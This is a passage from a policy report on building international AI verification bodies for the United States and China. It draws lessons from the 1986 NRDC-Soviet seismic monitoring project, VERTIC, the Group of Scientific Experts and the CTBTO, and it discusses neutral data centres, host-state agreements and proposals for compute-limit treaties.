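A third country could also host a mutually verified data centre. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, make it a central part of their plan. Suppose China wants to show that it trained a model within agreed rules. It will not let Americans read the training records. The Americans will not reveal all their tests, because a developer who knew them could prepare a model to pass. Both sides could instead send their material to a computer that neither of them controls alone:

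1. While the model trains in China, equipment in the Chinese data centre produces cryptographic commitments, which are short fingerprints of the data. The Americans receive the fingerprints but cannot use them to read the data.
2. China later sends the encrypted records to the neutral centre, which checks them against the fingerprints. If anyone has changed a record, they will not match.
3. The centre runs the American tests on the records, using code that both sides have examined.
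4. It releases the agreed result to both sides and deletes the sensitive data.

A third state or an international institution would run the centre. American and Chinese specialists would verify the construction, and in normal operation nothing would go in or out unless both sides agreed. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately. They note that using an existing building might save less time than expected, since inspectors would have to check every inch of it.

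Inspectors from each side would compare the finished centre with its plans, identify every machine and trace the connections. They would return whenever repairs were made, for random checks, and at either side's request. Cameras, microphones and other sensors would detect tampering without revealing what the chips were computing. The chips could also report which software they were running, but these reports can be trusted only if the hardware is sound. The most advanced chips are too complex to inspect fully, so the two sides would have to watch them being made, use older and simpler chips, or accept some risk of a back door.

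When an automated test cannot settle a dispute, a human assessor could study the records inside the centre and send out a single yes or no. Harack and colleagues suggest that even a flag visible from far outside would do. Because assessors' memories cannot be wiped like a computer's, they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

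Location still matters after both sides have inspected the centre, because the host country can seize it by force, stop engineers or spare parts at the border, and monitor signals from the building. Harack and colleagues therefore expect that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory without the other's consent. That would protect secrets, but it would also let a state that was about to fail a test destroy the evidence. Using several centres in different countries would reduce any one host's leverage.

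The biggest obstacle is security. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody has published a robust way to protect such a centre against a capable state, and opening it to inspectors from two rivals makes the problem harder. A research venue could start with a single rack of machines, a public model and no real secrets, and invite red teams to try to smuggle data out. Both governments would learn a lot from the results about the prospects for a full-scale centre.

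### How it differs from a "CERN for AI"

"CERN for AI" refers to a range of proposals, most of which would have countries pool money, researchers and very large numbers of AI chips to build advanced models. CERN can publish its physics freely, but members of a joint AI project would have to decide who could take copies of the weights back to their own countries if a model had military uses. A centre that only did verification would examine models that others had built. It could be much smaller and would be less likely to help a rival catch up.

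A research centre can be confused with the much larger neutral centres that Harack and colleagues also discuss, in which states would train and run their own models. A state that broke the agreement would risk losing the computing power it had placed there, which would give it a reason to stay in the agreement. Such a centre might be useful once an agreement exists, but for early research it would add enormous cost and a dispute over who controls the models. The charter of a research centre should therefore rule out training advanced models.

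### What the host-state agreement must settle

A host-state agreement is a contract between the venue and the country where it operates. Its form depends on who the members are. Governments can sign a treaty, but that takes time and may raise awkward questions of recognition, as it did for IIASA. Switzerland has a law of 2007 that lets its government grant immunities to some international bodies that are not full intergovernmental organisations, which could suit a laboratory run by institutes. Whatever the form, the agreement should cover at least these points:

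- Immunities: Police and courts should have no power to seize devices, data or records. Visiting engineers need protection from arrest and extradition for their official work, but not for ordinary crimes. The host should also promise not to monitor the laboratory's communications, although neither side should rely on that promise.
- Inspection of premises: Fire and electrical inspectors will need to enter, and so will the two sides' own specialists. The agreement should require an escort from each side and a record of every visit. In an emergency, firefighters can go in first, and both sides then treat every device in the affected rooms as suspect until they have checked it.
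- Import and removal of equipment: Customs officers should not open a sealed device unless both sides are present. Each delivery needs a named owner and a stated right to take it home, subject to the export licence it came with. The host should set a deadline for clearing spare parts, because a tap stuck at the airport for a month can hold up a whole test.
- Entry of people: The host should set the same time limit for processing visas for both sides and give reasons if it refuses one.
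- Withdrawal: The agreement should require notice, perhaps a year, and keep the immunities in force until the last device and engineer have left. It should say who may wipe which machines, and who pays to close or move the laboratory. It should also confirm that each side keeps its own copies of the shared records.

The withdrawal terms also need to cover a decision by the host to expel the laboratory. A new government might not want it there, or one of the rivals might pressure the host by threatening tariffs. The sponsors could ask a second country to agree in advance to take the laboratory, and could store spare devices there.

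## Universities, independent organisations and unofficial dialogues

A neutral centre has to wait for a host government to sign an agreement, but a university or charity can start as soon as it has some money and a willing partner abroad. Such groups have little authority, few secure buildings and hardly any large computers, but they can do more than hold meetings. In 1986 an American environmental group with no seismologists of its own set up instruments around the main Soviet nuclear test site, opening the first station six weeks after signing an agreement.

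### The 1986 agreement

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had become known for suing the US government. Its physicist Thomas Cochran wanted to put seismometers around the Nevada Test Site to detect secret American tests. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls realising that nobody would pay for a project that seemed to favour the Soviet Union, and that a colleague suggested monitoring both countries. Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. A Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also ask Reagan to join Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing, and that political demand ended the attempt.

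Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who advised Gorbachev, provided a better opening. In October 1985 he proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Cochran suggested that NRDC and the Academy jointly run three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The two organisations signed an agreement on 28 May.

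NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence in little more than a week, according to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987). It recruited seismologists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and the universities of Colorado and Nevada. The seismologists reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, but learned that they had no permission to go near the test site. Cochran got permission by signing a memorandum stating that the research did not need to record nuclear tests. The first station opened on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the site.

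On the Soviet side the project was unofficial only in form. The CPSU Central Committee endorsed the agreement in a resolution dated the day the first station opened, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA nuclear testing grounds* (1986). The resolution also put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet team and ordered coverage in Pravda and on television. Accounts differ on whether he had permission before then. Cochran says that Velikhov invited the Americans without all the permissions he needed and never got the rest. Velikhov said in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow* (1997) that he had already spoken to Gorbachev and had permission. Both accounts could be right if Gorbachev had agreed but the ministries had not. According to Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных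 испытаний* (2018), the defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons opposed any deal with the Americans on monitoring tests.

### What the governments restricted and what the stations recorded

After the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, the stations had to shut down for every Soviet test. A military official flew in a few days before each test to seal the instruments and returned the day after it. Getting the crews back to the remote sites took so long that by April the stations had been off about half the time. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the stations were meant to show that nobody was testing in secret and the shutdowns gave NRDC advance notice of each test. But the power to switch off the instruments also lets a host hide how large its tests are.

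The American restrictions were arguably worse. When NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose sites in Nevada, the Reagan administration said they could go there only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the cable method it wanted Moscow to accept. The seismologists refused, so they were given seven days in the United States and, while in California, chose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps. The permanent Nevada stations did not open until 1988. At one station, Soviet engineers installed their own recording system beside the American one.

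The Kazakh stations could still record American tests, which helped to settle a dispute about Soviet ones. American officials had accused Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit, based on tremors recorded far away. But the rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of a tremor than the rock beneath Semipalatinsk, so a Soviet explosion looks larger from a distance than an American one of the same size. Amramina and Pilipenko report that the amplitudes differed by more than a factor of two. In a commonly used formula, magnitude rises by about 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. Doubling the amplitude adds 0.3 to the magnitude, which makes an explosion look about 2.5 times as powerful (10^(0.3/0.75) ≈ 2.5), so a legal test of 80 kilotons could look like an illegal one of 200.

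A tremor loses the same share of its strength whichever way it travels along a path. Seismologists could therefore measure the loss using tremors from Nevada and use it to correct readings of Soviet tests, without recording any Soviet tests from nearby. The early results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

The teams also set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to see how small a blast they could detect. They concluded that three stations at this distance could reliably detect and locate explosions of about 10 tons, less than a ten-thousandth of the treaty limit. Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists already knew most of this. The project mainly made it harder for politicians to claim that nobody could verify a test ban.

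### What followed politically

On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. It was the first time the House had adopted a binding moratorium, and NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the project some of the credit. The project probably did help win the vote, though the firmest claims that it did come from the people who ran it. The House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate that autumn, and Congress did not force a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

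The project's effect on the monitoring system is easier to trace. NRDC had offered from early on to hand the project over to the US government. In 1988 the partners began moving the stations to other parts of the Soviet Union, and the US government took over the funding from NRDC. The June 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty named three stations that the United States would use to measure Soviet tests (Cochran, 1990, *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*). Two of them, at Arti and Obninsk, came from the relocated NRDC network, which had begun as an unofficial experiment four years earlier.

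Joint research can also help a government to delay. Cochran quotes Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan defence official, who wrote in 1988 that the more time went into yield-measurement experiments, the easier it would be to resist a full test ban. A government that wanted to look busy could use a joint AI project in the same way, so the project's sponsors should set a date by which both sides say publicly what the results allow.

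### A warhead aboard a cruiser

Cochran and Velikhov discussed what to do next as they flew home from Nevada in 1988. The two governments had agreed the previous December to experiment with verifying limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but had done nothing since. The US Navy refused to let Soviet inspectors aboard its ships or to say which of them carried nuclear weapons.

On 5 July 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested radiation detectors on the Slava, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta with one nuclear missile aboard. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011) says that Gorbachev ordered the navy to provide the warhead over the strenuous objections of a weapons laboratory's director. The Americans had brought two germanium detectors, which identify materials by the energy of their gamma rays. One had broken on the journey, and they placed the other on the launch tube, about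 70 centimetres from the warhead. A KGB officer stood over them as they worked. Their hosts had allowed them ten minutes, but they collected data for about 24 by adding periods for "setup" and "calibration".

The detector clearly identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Fetter and von Hippel (1990) explain in *The Black Sea Experiment* that it also showed that some of the uranium had previously been inside a reactor. The inspectors didn't need this information to confirm that the missile was nuclear. A Soviet helicopter carrying neutron detectors found the warhead from about 70 metres away. Two other Soviet systems missed it, and the scientists agreed that shielding could defeat all the methods they had tried.

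The American team concluded that its readings revealed no sensitive details of the design. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore later compared the readings with a library of American warheads, and Cochran heard that they had worked out the warhead's general type. He thought this was harmless, but the Russian weapons laboratories disputed that such measurements were safe. Power readings from a training run could cause the same problem, because an AI company can compare them with records of its own runs. Cochran had already suggested a remedy in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (1989), an analyser that would have acted as a simple information barrier by recording only whether certain gamma-ray energies were present.

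Some months after the experiment, he also learned that the Soviet navy used the helicopter system to spy on American ships. Security officers will reasonably ask whether an AI monitoring tool can also be used for spying.

### What VERTIC can do without a laboratory

The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a London charity, also dates from 1986. Its founders wanted to study whether a test ban could be verified, according to the Acronym Institute. Its work has since expanded to include chemical and biological weapons and UN sanctions. In the year to October 2024 it had an income of £1.73 million and ran more than 20 projects, according to its *Trustees' report and financial statements* (2024). Its funders included the American, British, Canadian and Norwegian governments and the European Union. The Charity Commission's *The Verification Research Training and Information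 Centre (VERTIC)* lists 13 employees in 2022.

| What VERTIC does | Example | Possible AI counterpart | Laboratory needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses open data | Announced a Chinese nuclear test in 1993 within three hours | Tracking the construction and power supply of data centres | No |
| Helps with national laws | Taught participants from six countries to draft laws on biological weapons | Drafting rules for registers of large clusters | No |
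| Brings specialists together | Ran a technical exchange between Britain and China from 2014 to 2016 | Hosting work on claims and protocols | No |
| Observes trials | Took part in British-Norwegian work on dismantling warheads | Reporting whether both teams followed the test plan | Yes, but a partner can provide it |

The 1993 announcement shows how much a small group can do with public information. VERTIC's *Science: a Force Multiplier for Disarmament* (2019) describes a program that checked bulletins from an American earthquake service every half hour and sounded an alarm when it found a suspicious tremor. VERTIC combined the bulletins with commercial satellite images to estimate the size of the explosion and locate the shaft. A similar group monitoring AI could use public information and satellite images to spot a large new data centre, but the images would not show whether the chips inside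 were training a model.

The exchange with China is also an encouraging precedent. British and Chinese officials and scholars discussed how China might verify the dismantling of warheads, a subject on which the two countries had no other dialogue at the time. But the British Foreign Office paid for the exchange, and a Chinese partner in an AI project might want more varied funders than VERTIC has.

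VERTIC could not build a network tap or attack one, and an AI counterpart with similar means would need a partner for both. For its study of North Korea's nuclear programme, VERTIC borrowed modelling software from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory. Its funding also comes in small amounts, averaging less than £87,000 per project that year. VERTIC says organisations like it have chronic difficulty keeping steady core and administrative support. A team that had to maintain the same devices for years would struggle to work with such small and unsteady funding.

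### Linking universities to laboratories

Universities can supply some of what VERTIC lacks, and the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, has paid to connect them with its laboratories. In 2014 it awarded $25 million over five years to the Consortium for Verification Technology. The University of Michigan led the consortium, which included about a dozen universities, among them Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several national laboratories. Students worked on detectors and methods for verifying warheads, spent time at the laboratories and had laboratory scientists as mentors. The agency wanted future employees as well as research. A successor, also led by Michigan, received another $25 million in 2019.

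An AI consortium could work similarly, with universities building prototypes and laboratories lending test equipment and experienced red-teamers. Chinese universities could not simply join it, because American law would keep their students out of the weapons laboratories. The United States and China could instead each fund their own consortium, and the universities in them could exchange visitors and repeat each other's experiments on campus. American export rules generally exempt research results that a university intends to publish, but not the AI accelerators used to produce them.

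### Talking, writing and experimenting

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track II dialogue on AI in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum convenes, bring together leading scientists and have held five sessions since October 2023, according to China Focus. At the Beijing session in March 2024, American and Chinese participants agreed on "red lines" that AI developers should not cross, including AI systems that copy themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for international funds to support research on safety and verification.

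Some of these dialogues have led to joint publications. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams produced a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. It helps each side understand what the other means but does not reconcile the definitions. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing, have written together about international scientific assessments of AI risk. The paper on verification that Chinese and Western specialists published in November 2026 comes closest to joint verification research.

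Nobody has publicly reported a joint American-Chinese experiment on an AI verification tool. Unofficial groups have therefore done much of the work that requires only meetings, but almost none of the work that requires hardware.

One reason is that talking is much easier to keep safe. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, list subjects that specialists can discuss with little risk of helping a rival build dangerous AI or revealing what their own country can do, such as lessons from regulation and ways to organise safety tests. They warn that participants might still give something away by mentioning which research their companies are funding. Their analysis does not cover the risk of espionage when people travel to meetings, or projects to build equipment together. Some participants are also cautious about going further. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the collection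 by Xiao and colleagues, advises the two countries to first build on principles they have already agreed in military AI and not rush into technical cooperation. He sees more room for joint work on civilian risks.

### Authority, premises and machines

NRDC had no authority either, but its partner could get decisions from Gorbachev. An AI project would need a Chinese scientist with similar access, and someone in Washington who could at least prevent a refusal. NRDC's chairman knew the Deputy Secretary of State, who sent a letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the project. NRDC took that as permission. Such permission has limits. The administration never banned the project, but its handling of visas kept Soviet scientists away from the American stations for well over a year.

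The project also did not need secure premises. The stations stood on granite hills in open country, and their recordings held no secrets that either team had to protect from the other. Experiments with a public AI model and a simple power sensor could be just as open. But a university would be a poor place to store a device that both sides must trust for years, or a list of ways to defeat it, because students and cleaners come and go and few campuses have guards who would notice an intelligence officer.

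Scripps lent most of the first instruments, and NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year, roughly $7 million in today's money. A large foundation could afford that, and it would pay for a useful set of AI experiments. But a seismometer can detect an explosion from 200 kilometres away, while a network tap has to be inside the data centre, so an unofficial group needs the owner's consent. Companies will be slow to agree, but many universities own small clusters and can allow experiments on them, subject to export law and their own security rules.

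The 1986 case therefore answers the objection for small, open experiments that both governments at least tolerate, but it does little to answer it for red-teaming or trials in commercial data centres.

### Who looks independent to whom

Western partners have good reason to ask whether a Chinese university is expressing its own views or the government's. They would have had the same reason to question the Soviet Academy in 1986, when it answered to the government and the Communist Party had ordered its propaganda department to publicise the Academy's joint seismic project with the Americans. The Americans could still trust the recordings because their own seismologists ran the instruments alongside the Soviet team. A partner's independence matters much more when it is giving an opinion on Chinese policy than when both sides are taking measurements together.

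Chinese partners may be just as doubtful about private Western money. According to China Focus, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, while Open Philanthropy and similar donors support other work of this kind. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a verification tool built with such money would be as strict with American companies as with Chinese ones. American officials may worry instead that organisations which want an agreement will overlook flaws in the tools needed to verify it. Both sides could distrust Concordia AI, because it is registered in Beijing and its founder used to be affiliated with an Oxford research centre.

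NRDC had the same weakness. It openly wanted a test ban and set out to show that verification was no obstacle. But it left the measurements to university scientists, who did not all share its aims. One San Diego seismologist told the Los Angeles Times before leaving that he had no political axe to grind and strongly suspected the Soviets of having more than scientific motives. An AI project would benefit from having a few people like him on each team and letting them publish without asking the funder.

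## Technical bodies tied to a treaty or negotiation

When Cochran's seismologists set up their stations in Kazakhstan in 1986, an official group in Geneva had already spent ten years working out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Governments from both blocs had appointed its members. Formal multilateral negotiations on the ban began only in 1994. The states that signed the resulting treaty in 1996 created a second body, the CTBTO Preparatory Commission, to build the monitoring system.

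An expert group does research before there is a treaty and needs only a mandate to start, while a commission builds what a signed treaty prescribes. Proposals for "a CTBTO for AI" tend to conflate the two. The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on AI, so a commission would have nothing to build, but they could set up an expert group now.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

In July 1973 seismologists met in Geneva at what is now the Conference on Disarmament. Console (2025), who represented Italy there, writes in *The GSE Story* that two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, came away convinced that occasional meetings would lead to nothing concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

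The group's task was to specify a monitoring system of seismic stations, data links and analysis centres. It had no power to negotiate. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) points out that governments created the group when they had little or no appetite for the treaty itself. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, says that nobody treated its work as a commitment to start negotiations. That probably made it easier for reluctant governments to take part.

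Experts from 21 member states and six invited countries attended at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the opening session in August 1976 but had joined by the following summer. A Chinese expert appears in the group's photograph of July 1986, a decade after it began. Both cases suggest that a group can start without some important states and keep places open for them.

Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian, was the group's scientific secretary for all 20 years. The group had only two chairmen, both Swedish, and the second, Dahlman, thinks this continuity was one of the main reasons it succeeded. International bodies more often rotate the chairmanship.

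The group had no laboratory. It met for about four weeks a year, and its members did the experimental work at their home institutes. Norway alone contributed more than 100 working papers, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. NORSAR is a Norwegian seismic institute that the US Defense Department helped fund for decades.

In March 1978, 19 months after its first session, the group published a design with more than 50 stations and two levels of data. Each station would routinely send a few numbers about every tremor, such as its arrival time and strength. A data centre could then request the full recording of any event that looked interesting, which was many orders of magnitude larger. The treaty's monitoring system still follows this basic design. An AI verification system could work similarly. Network taps would routinely release short fingerprints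 of the traffic, and the verifier would request the underlying records of only a few jobs, to be checked behind an information barrier.

### Three global trials

The group tested its ideas in many small experiments and three large ones.

| Trial | Stations | Data centres | What fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington area | Equipment and standardisation needed more work |
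| 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 in 34 countries | The same three and Canberra | Four centres were more than the system needed; the software was inadequate for the next trial |
| January 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary, with 60 countries taking part | Arlington, Virginia | The plan had called for 58 primary stations |

The 1984 trial took place less than a year after the Soviet Union walked out of nuclear arms talks with the United States. Analysts at each station measured the tremors and sent the figures over the weather services' network. The three centres, two of them in or near the rival capitals, then separately worked out where the tremors had started.

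By 1991 stations could also send digital recordings. The four centres took turns merging their results into a single list, and the experience convinced the group that the final system should have only one centre. Data volumes had reached 3.1 megabytes a day, compared with 36 gigabytes in today's system.

The software was a harder problem. A data centre has to work out which signals at dozens of stations come from the same tremor. Older programs started with a trial location and searched from there. The 1995 trial used a method developed by NORSAR's scientists, which lays a grid over the globe and checks, for each point, whether signals reached the stations when they would have if the tremor had occurred there.

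That trial ran from a prototype International Data Centre in Arlington, Virginia. The centre had about 50 full-time staff, and about ten people from other countries worked there for periods alongside the Americans. Its analysts reviewed and published details of 99,212 events. The United States paid the centre's running costs, an estimated $30 million a year, and paid for many of the communication links. By comparison, funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees described earlier.

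After the treaty opened for signature, the centre kept running until March 2000 while the Preparatory Commission built up its own centre in Vienna. The United States donated the software, and Console says the last release reached Vienna early in 2002. Some of the people moved to Vienna too. Bernt Hokland, NORSAR's chief seismic analyst, spent eight months in Arlington in 1995 and later worked as a lead analyst in Vienna for seven years.

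The data centre of a joint project was therefore on the territory of one of the main rivals for five years. Other states seem to have accepted this because they received the data, could send staff, and expected the work to move. They also already had years of practice with parallel centres. An AI project could follow the same order, starting with one analysis centre in each country and moving to a single centre once both sides had seen that the centres' results agreed.

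### What the trials left out

Dahlman says the group had to limit itself to seismology for political reasons. As a result, when negotiations began, countries had shared little experience of measuring other signs of a nuclear explosion, such as underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. The negotiators had to form another expert group to catch up. They also considered satellites, which looked too expensive, and sensors for flashes of light and electromagnetic pulses, which too few countries understood, but left both out of the system.

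An AI group that worked only on network taps would risk the same result. It would do better to run at least a small trial of each kind of tool, even the unpromising ones, so that negotiators have some shared evidence about each.

The group was also slow, taking eight years to reach its first global trial. Seismologists could work at that pace because the Earth did not change in the meantime, but AI chips from 2026 will be obsolete long before 2034.

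The Conference on Disarmament was a good sponsor for the research, but good research did not guarantee a treaty. The conference works by consensus, so it could not adopt the final text when India and Iran opposed it in August 1996. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

### The commission in Vienna

The signatories set up the Preparatory Commission in November 1996. Its main tasks are to promote the treaty and build the verification system so that it is ready when the treaty enters into force (CTBTO, 2026). A state becomes a member by signing, whether or not it ratifies, so the United States and China have been full members from the beginning.

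The members try to decide by consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds vote. One working group handles administration and another handles verification. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) shows that the verification group met in April 1997 with Dahlman in the chair, less than a year after the scientific group's last session. A Provisional Technical Secretariat does the daily work until the treaty enters into force.

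The treaty provides for 337 facilities: 170 seismic stations, 80 that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 for low-frequency sound, 11 for underwater sound, and 16 laboratories. By November 2021 the secretariat had certified 303 of them, about 90 percent, and it has certified a few more since. India objected to the treaty and refused to have any stations on its territory listed, so the list still shows four locations as "to be determined". The secretariat did not certify the first station in China until the end of 2016.

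The system detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the secretariat promptly reported them to the signatories. Every signatory can get both the raw data and the analysis. The secretariat does not say who has broken the treaty. An article published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspection agency, says that states make that assessment through a political process and that the system gives them a common base of information for it. Ringdal and colleagues warn that this arrangement works less well for developing countries, which may not have the experts to interpret the data.

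Of the three jobs described at the start, the Commission handles operation and leaves judgement to others. This division would also suit AI, but equal access to raw data would not, because readings from inside a rival's data centre could reveal secrets. Both sides could instead have equal access to the agreed answers, the device designs and the results of every device test.

### Thirty years without a treaty in force

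The test ban treaty will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. An earlier treaty on chemical weapons required just 65 ratifications, from any countries, and by 1996 it was close to taking effect without the two largest owners of such weapons. To avoid a repeat, the test ban negotiators listed every member of the conference that had nuclear reactors, which gave each of the 44 states a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

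In 2021, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was eight ratifications short of entering into force. Russia revoked its ratification on 8 November 2023, according to CTBTO's *Frequently asked questions*, raising the number to nine. The United States and China signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, but neither has ratified it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999.

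This has affected the monitoring stations less than one might expect. Russia remains a signatory and said it would keep operating its stations. But without a treaty in force, no state has to send data. In August 2019, after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test range, several Russian radiation monitoring stations stopped transmitting for a time, and Russia pointed out that participation was voluntary. Under a similar voluntary arrangement, a tap in a data centre could stop transmitting when its data was most needed.

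On-site inspection has suffered more. Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test can ask for inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres, if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council agree. That council does not exist yet, so the Commission has only been able to rehearse, with large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. In Jordan, inspectors spent about five weeks near the Dead Sea searching for evidence of an imaginary explosion. Such exercises can train people and expose faulty equipment before any state has to accept a real inspection. An AI body could hold them in a borrowed data centre.

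The delay has also kept the monitoring system essentially as negotiators designed it in 1996, because states can change its technologies only after the treaty enters into force. Dahlman notes that scientists have since built many other seismic stations of the same quality, and that the official stations can monitor an area far better with these than alone. He warns that verification systems defined in a treaty risk becoming obsolete. For AI, this could happen within two or three years. A treaty would be better if it stated what each side must demonstrate and let a technical body replace the tools.

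Funding is another weakness. The Commission spends about $130 million a year, and signatories contribute on a scale based on the one for UN dues. The United States pays the largest share, between a fifth and a quarter. A member more than a year behind loses its vote until it pays. That threat is useful against a small state, but it would be nearly useless in an AI body that existed mainly for two members, because the body could hardly continue without either of them. Such a body would need a reserve large enough to cover a year of missed payments from either side.

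### Where the comparison with earthquakes fails

Because seismic waves cross borders, Norway could detect Soviet explosions without Soviet permission. NORSAR's large array could record explosions in Kazakhstan from about 4,000 kilometres away, and in December 1988 both it and a much smaller array detected a Soviet test of roughly 0.2 kilotons. Computation sends out no such signal, and Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of each other's computing from outside, although they can observe broad indicators such as investment in chips and power supply. A third country could therefore contribute engineers and ideas to an AI group but very little monitoring data.

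Earthquakes also gave the seismologists free test material, and the trials relied mostly on it. Thousands of earthquakes happen every year, nobody owns them, and their records contain no trade secrets. An AI group would have to make its own test material by running public models on borrowed machines.

Companies own most AI hardware. A government could offer a seismic station run by a national institute without asking anyone else, as Norway did in 1978 when its foreign minister promised the use of the NORSAR array for a future treaty. To offer a Microsoft data centre, the White House would need the company's consent or a new law. An AI group should therefore include engineers from cloud and chip companies from the start.

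Perhaps the most important difference is that the seismic trials recorded earthquakes, which nobody was trying to hide. The trials tested whether many countries could collect, send and interpret data together, but hardly tested whether a determined state could fool them. An AI trial would need a red team to answer the main question, which is whether a state could cheat without being detected.

Some of the methods apply well to AI. NORSAR developed a way to estimate the largest explosion that could have gone unnoticed at a given place and time. Compute accounting can similarly show the largest training run that would fit into the unverified chip-hours. The group's practices would transfer too: common data formats, trials with published shortcomings, and a single design that improved as computers got better.

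### Proposals for a treaty body

An AI agreement might not need an international institution. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether one is desirable. They think institutions are most valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together, which suggests that two states could manage without one. They also note that members must be able to see enough of an institution's work to trust it, but that an institution that leaks cannot do sensitive work.

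Harack and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect verification. In direct verification, a state or an international body examines another state's activities. In indirect verification, it relies on an intermediary, typically a domestic regulator. For example, an international organisation might only check whether each country had put the agreed standards into its own law, as happens in civil aviation. Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to prefer direct verification because it gives more reliable information, and those being verified to prefer indirect verification because it protects their secrets. Between the United States and China, indirect checks would probably not convince either side on their own, because each would doubt the other's regulator. An expert group can postpone the choice between direct and indirect verification, since both need working tools.

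*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much more definite plan. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and they want to halt its development. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. Other states would join the agreement over time, and some might gain seats on the council.

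The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand of them would reach that limit in about a month. The coalition would locate existing chips, bring them into monitored facilities and track new ones.

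Scher and colleagues believe this would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when the paper was written, but concede that the political will does not exist. Their confidence depends partly on how strict the plan is. Inspectors need less refined tools if they can gather the chips in known places and stop most large training runs than if they must let companies train freely within limits. A milder agreement may be easier to sign but would need more research first.

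The plan also gives special support to independent checking by the United States and China. That is sensible because a council of two cannot outvote either member. If the United States accused China of a secret training run, the council would be divided, and each government would rely on its own evidence. The technical body would be most useful for ensuring that the two governments shared some of that evidence.

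As a research venue, any such body has the drawback of coming too late. It can adopt tools that already exist, and it might take over a laboratory, as the CTBTO in Vienna took over the work of the prototype data centre in Arlington. The CTBTO could advise on training inspectors and running a shared data centre, but hosting AI research would go well beyond its mandate and require the agreement of more than 180 signatories.

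### Who could sponsor an expert group

Such a group needs a political body to give it a mandate and receive its reports. Dahlman says the link to the Conference on Disarmament made it easier for states to send experts and to invest heavily in stations and tests. Each obvious sponsor for an AI group has a problem involving one of the rivals.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and its main product is an annual report summarising existing research, whereas the 1976 group ran trials of its designs. The group could do this because governments had nominated its members and the members' institutes had stations and computers to contribute. The panel's remit also excludes military matters, which a verification group could hardly avoid because the same computing cluster can serve a company and an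 army.

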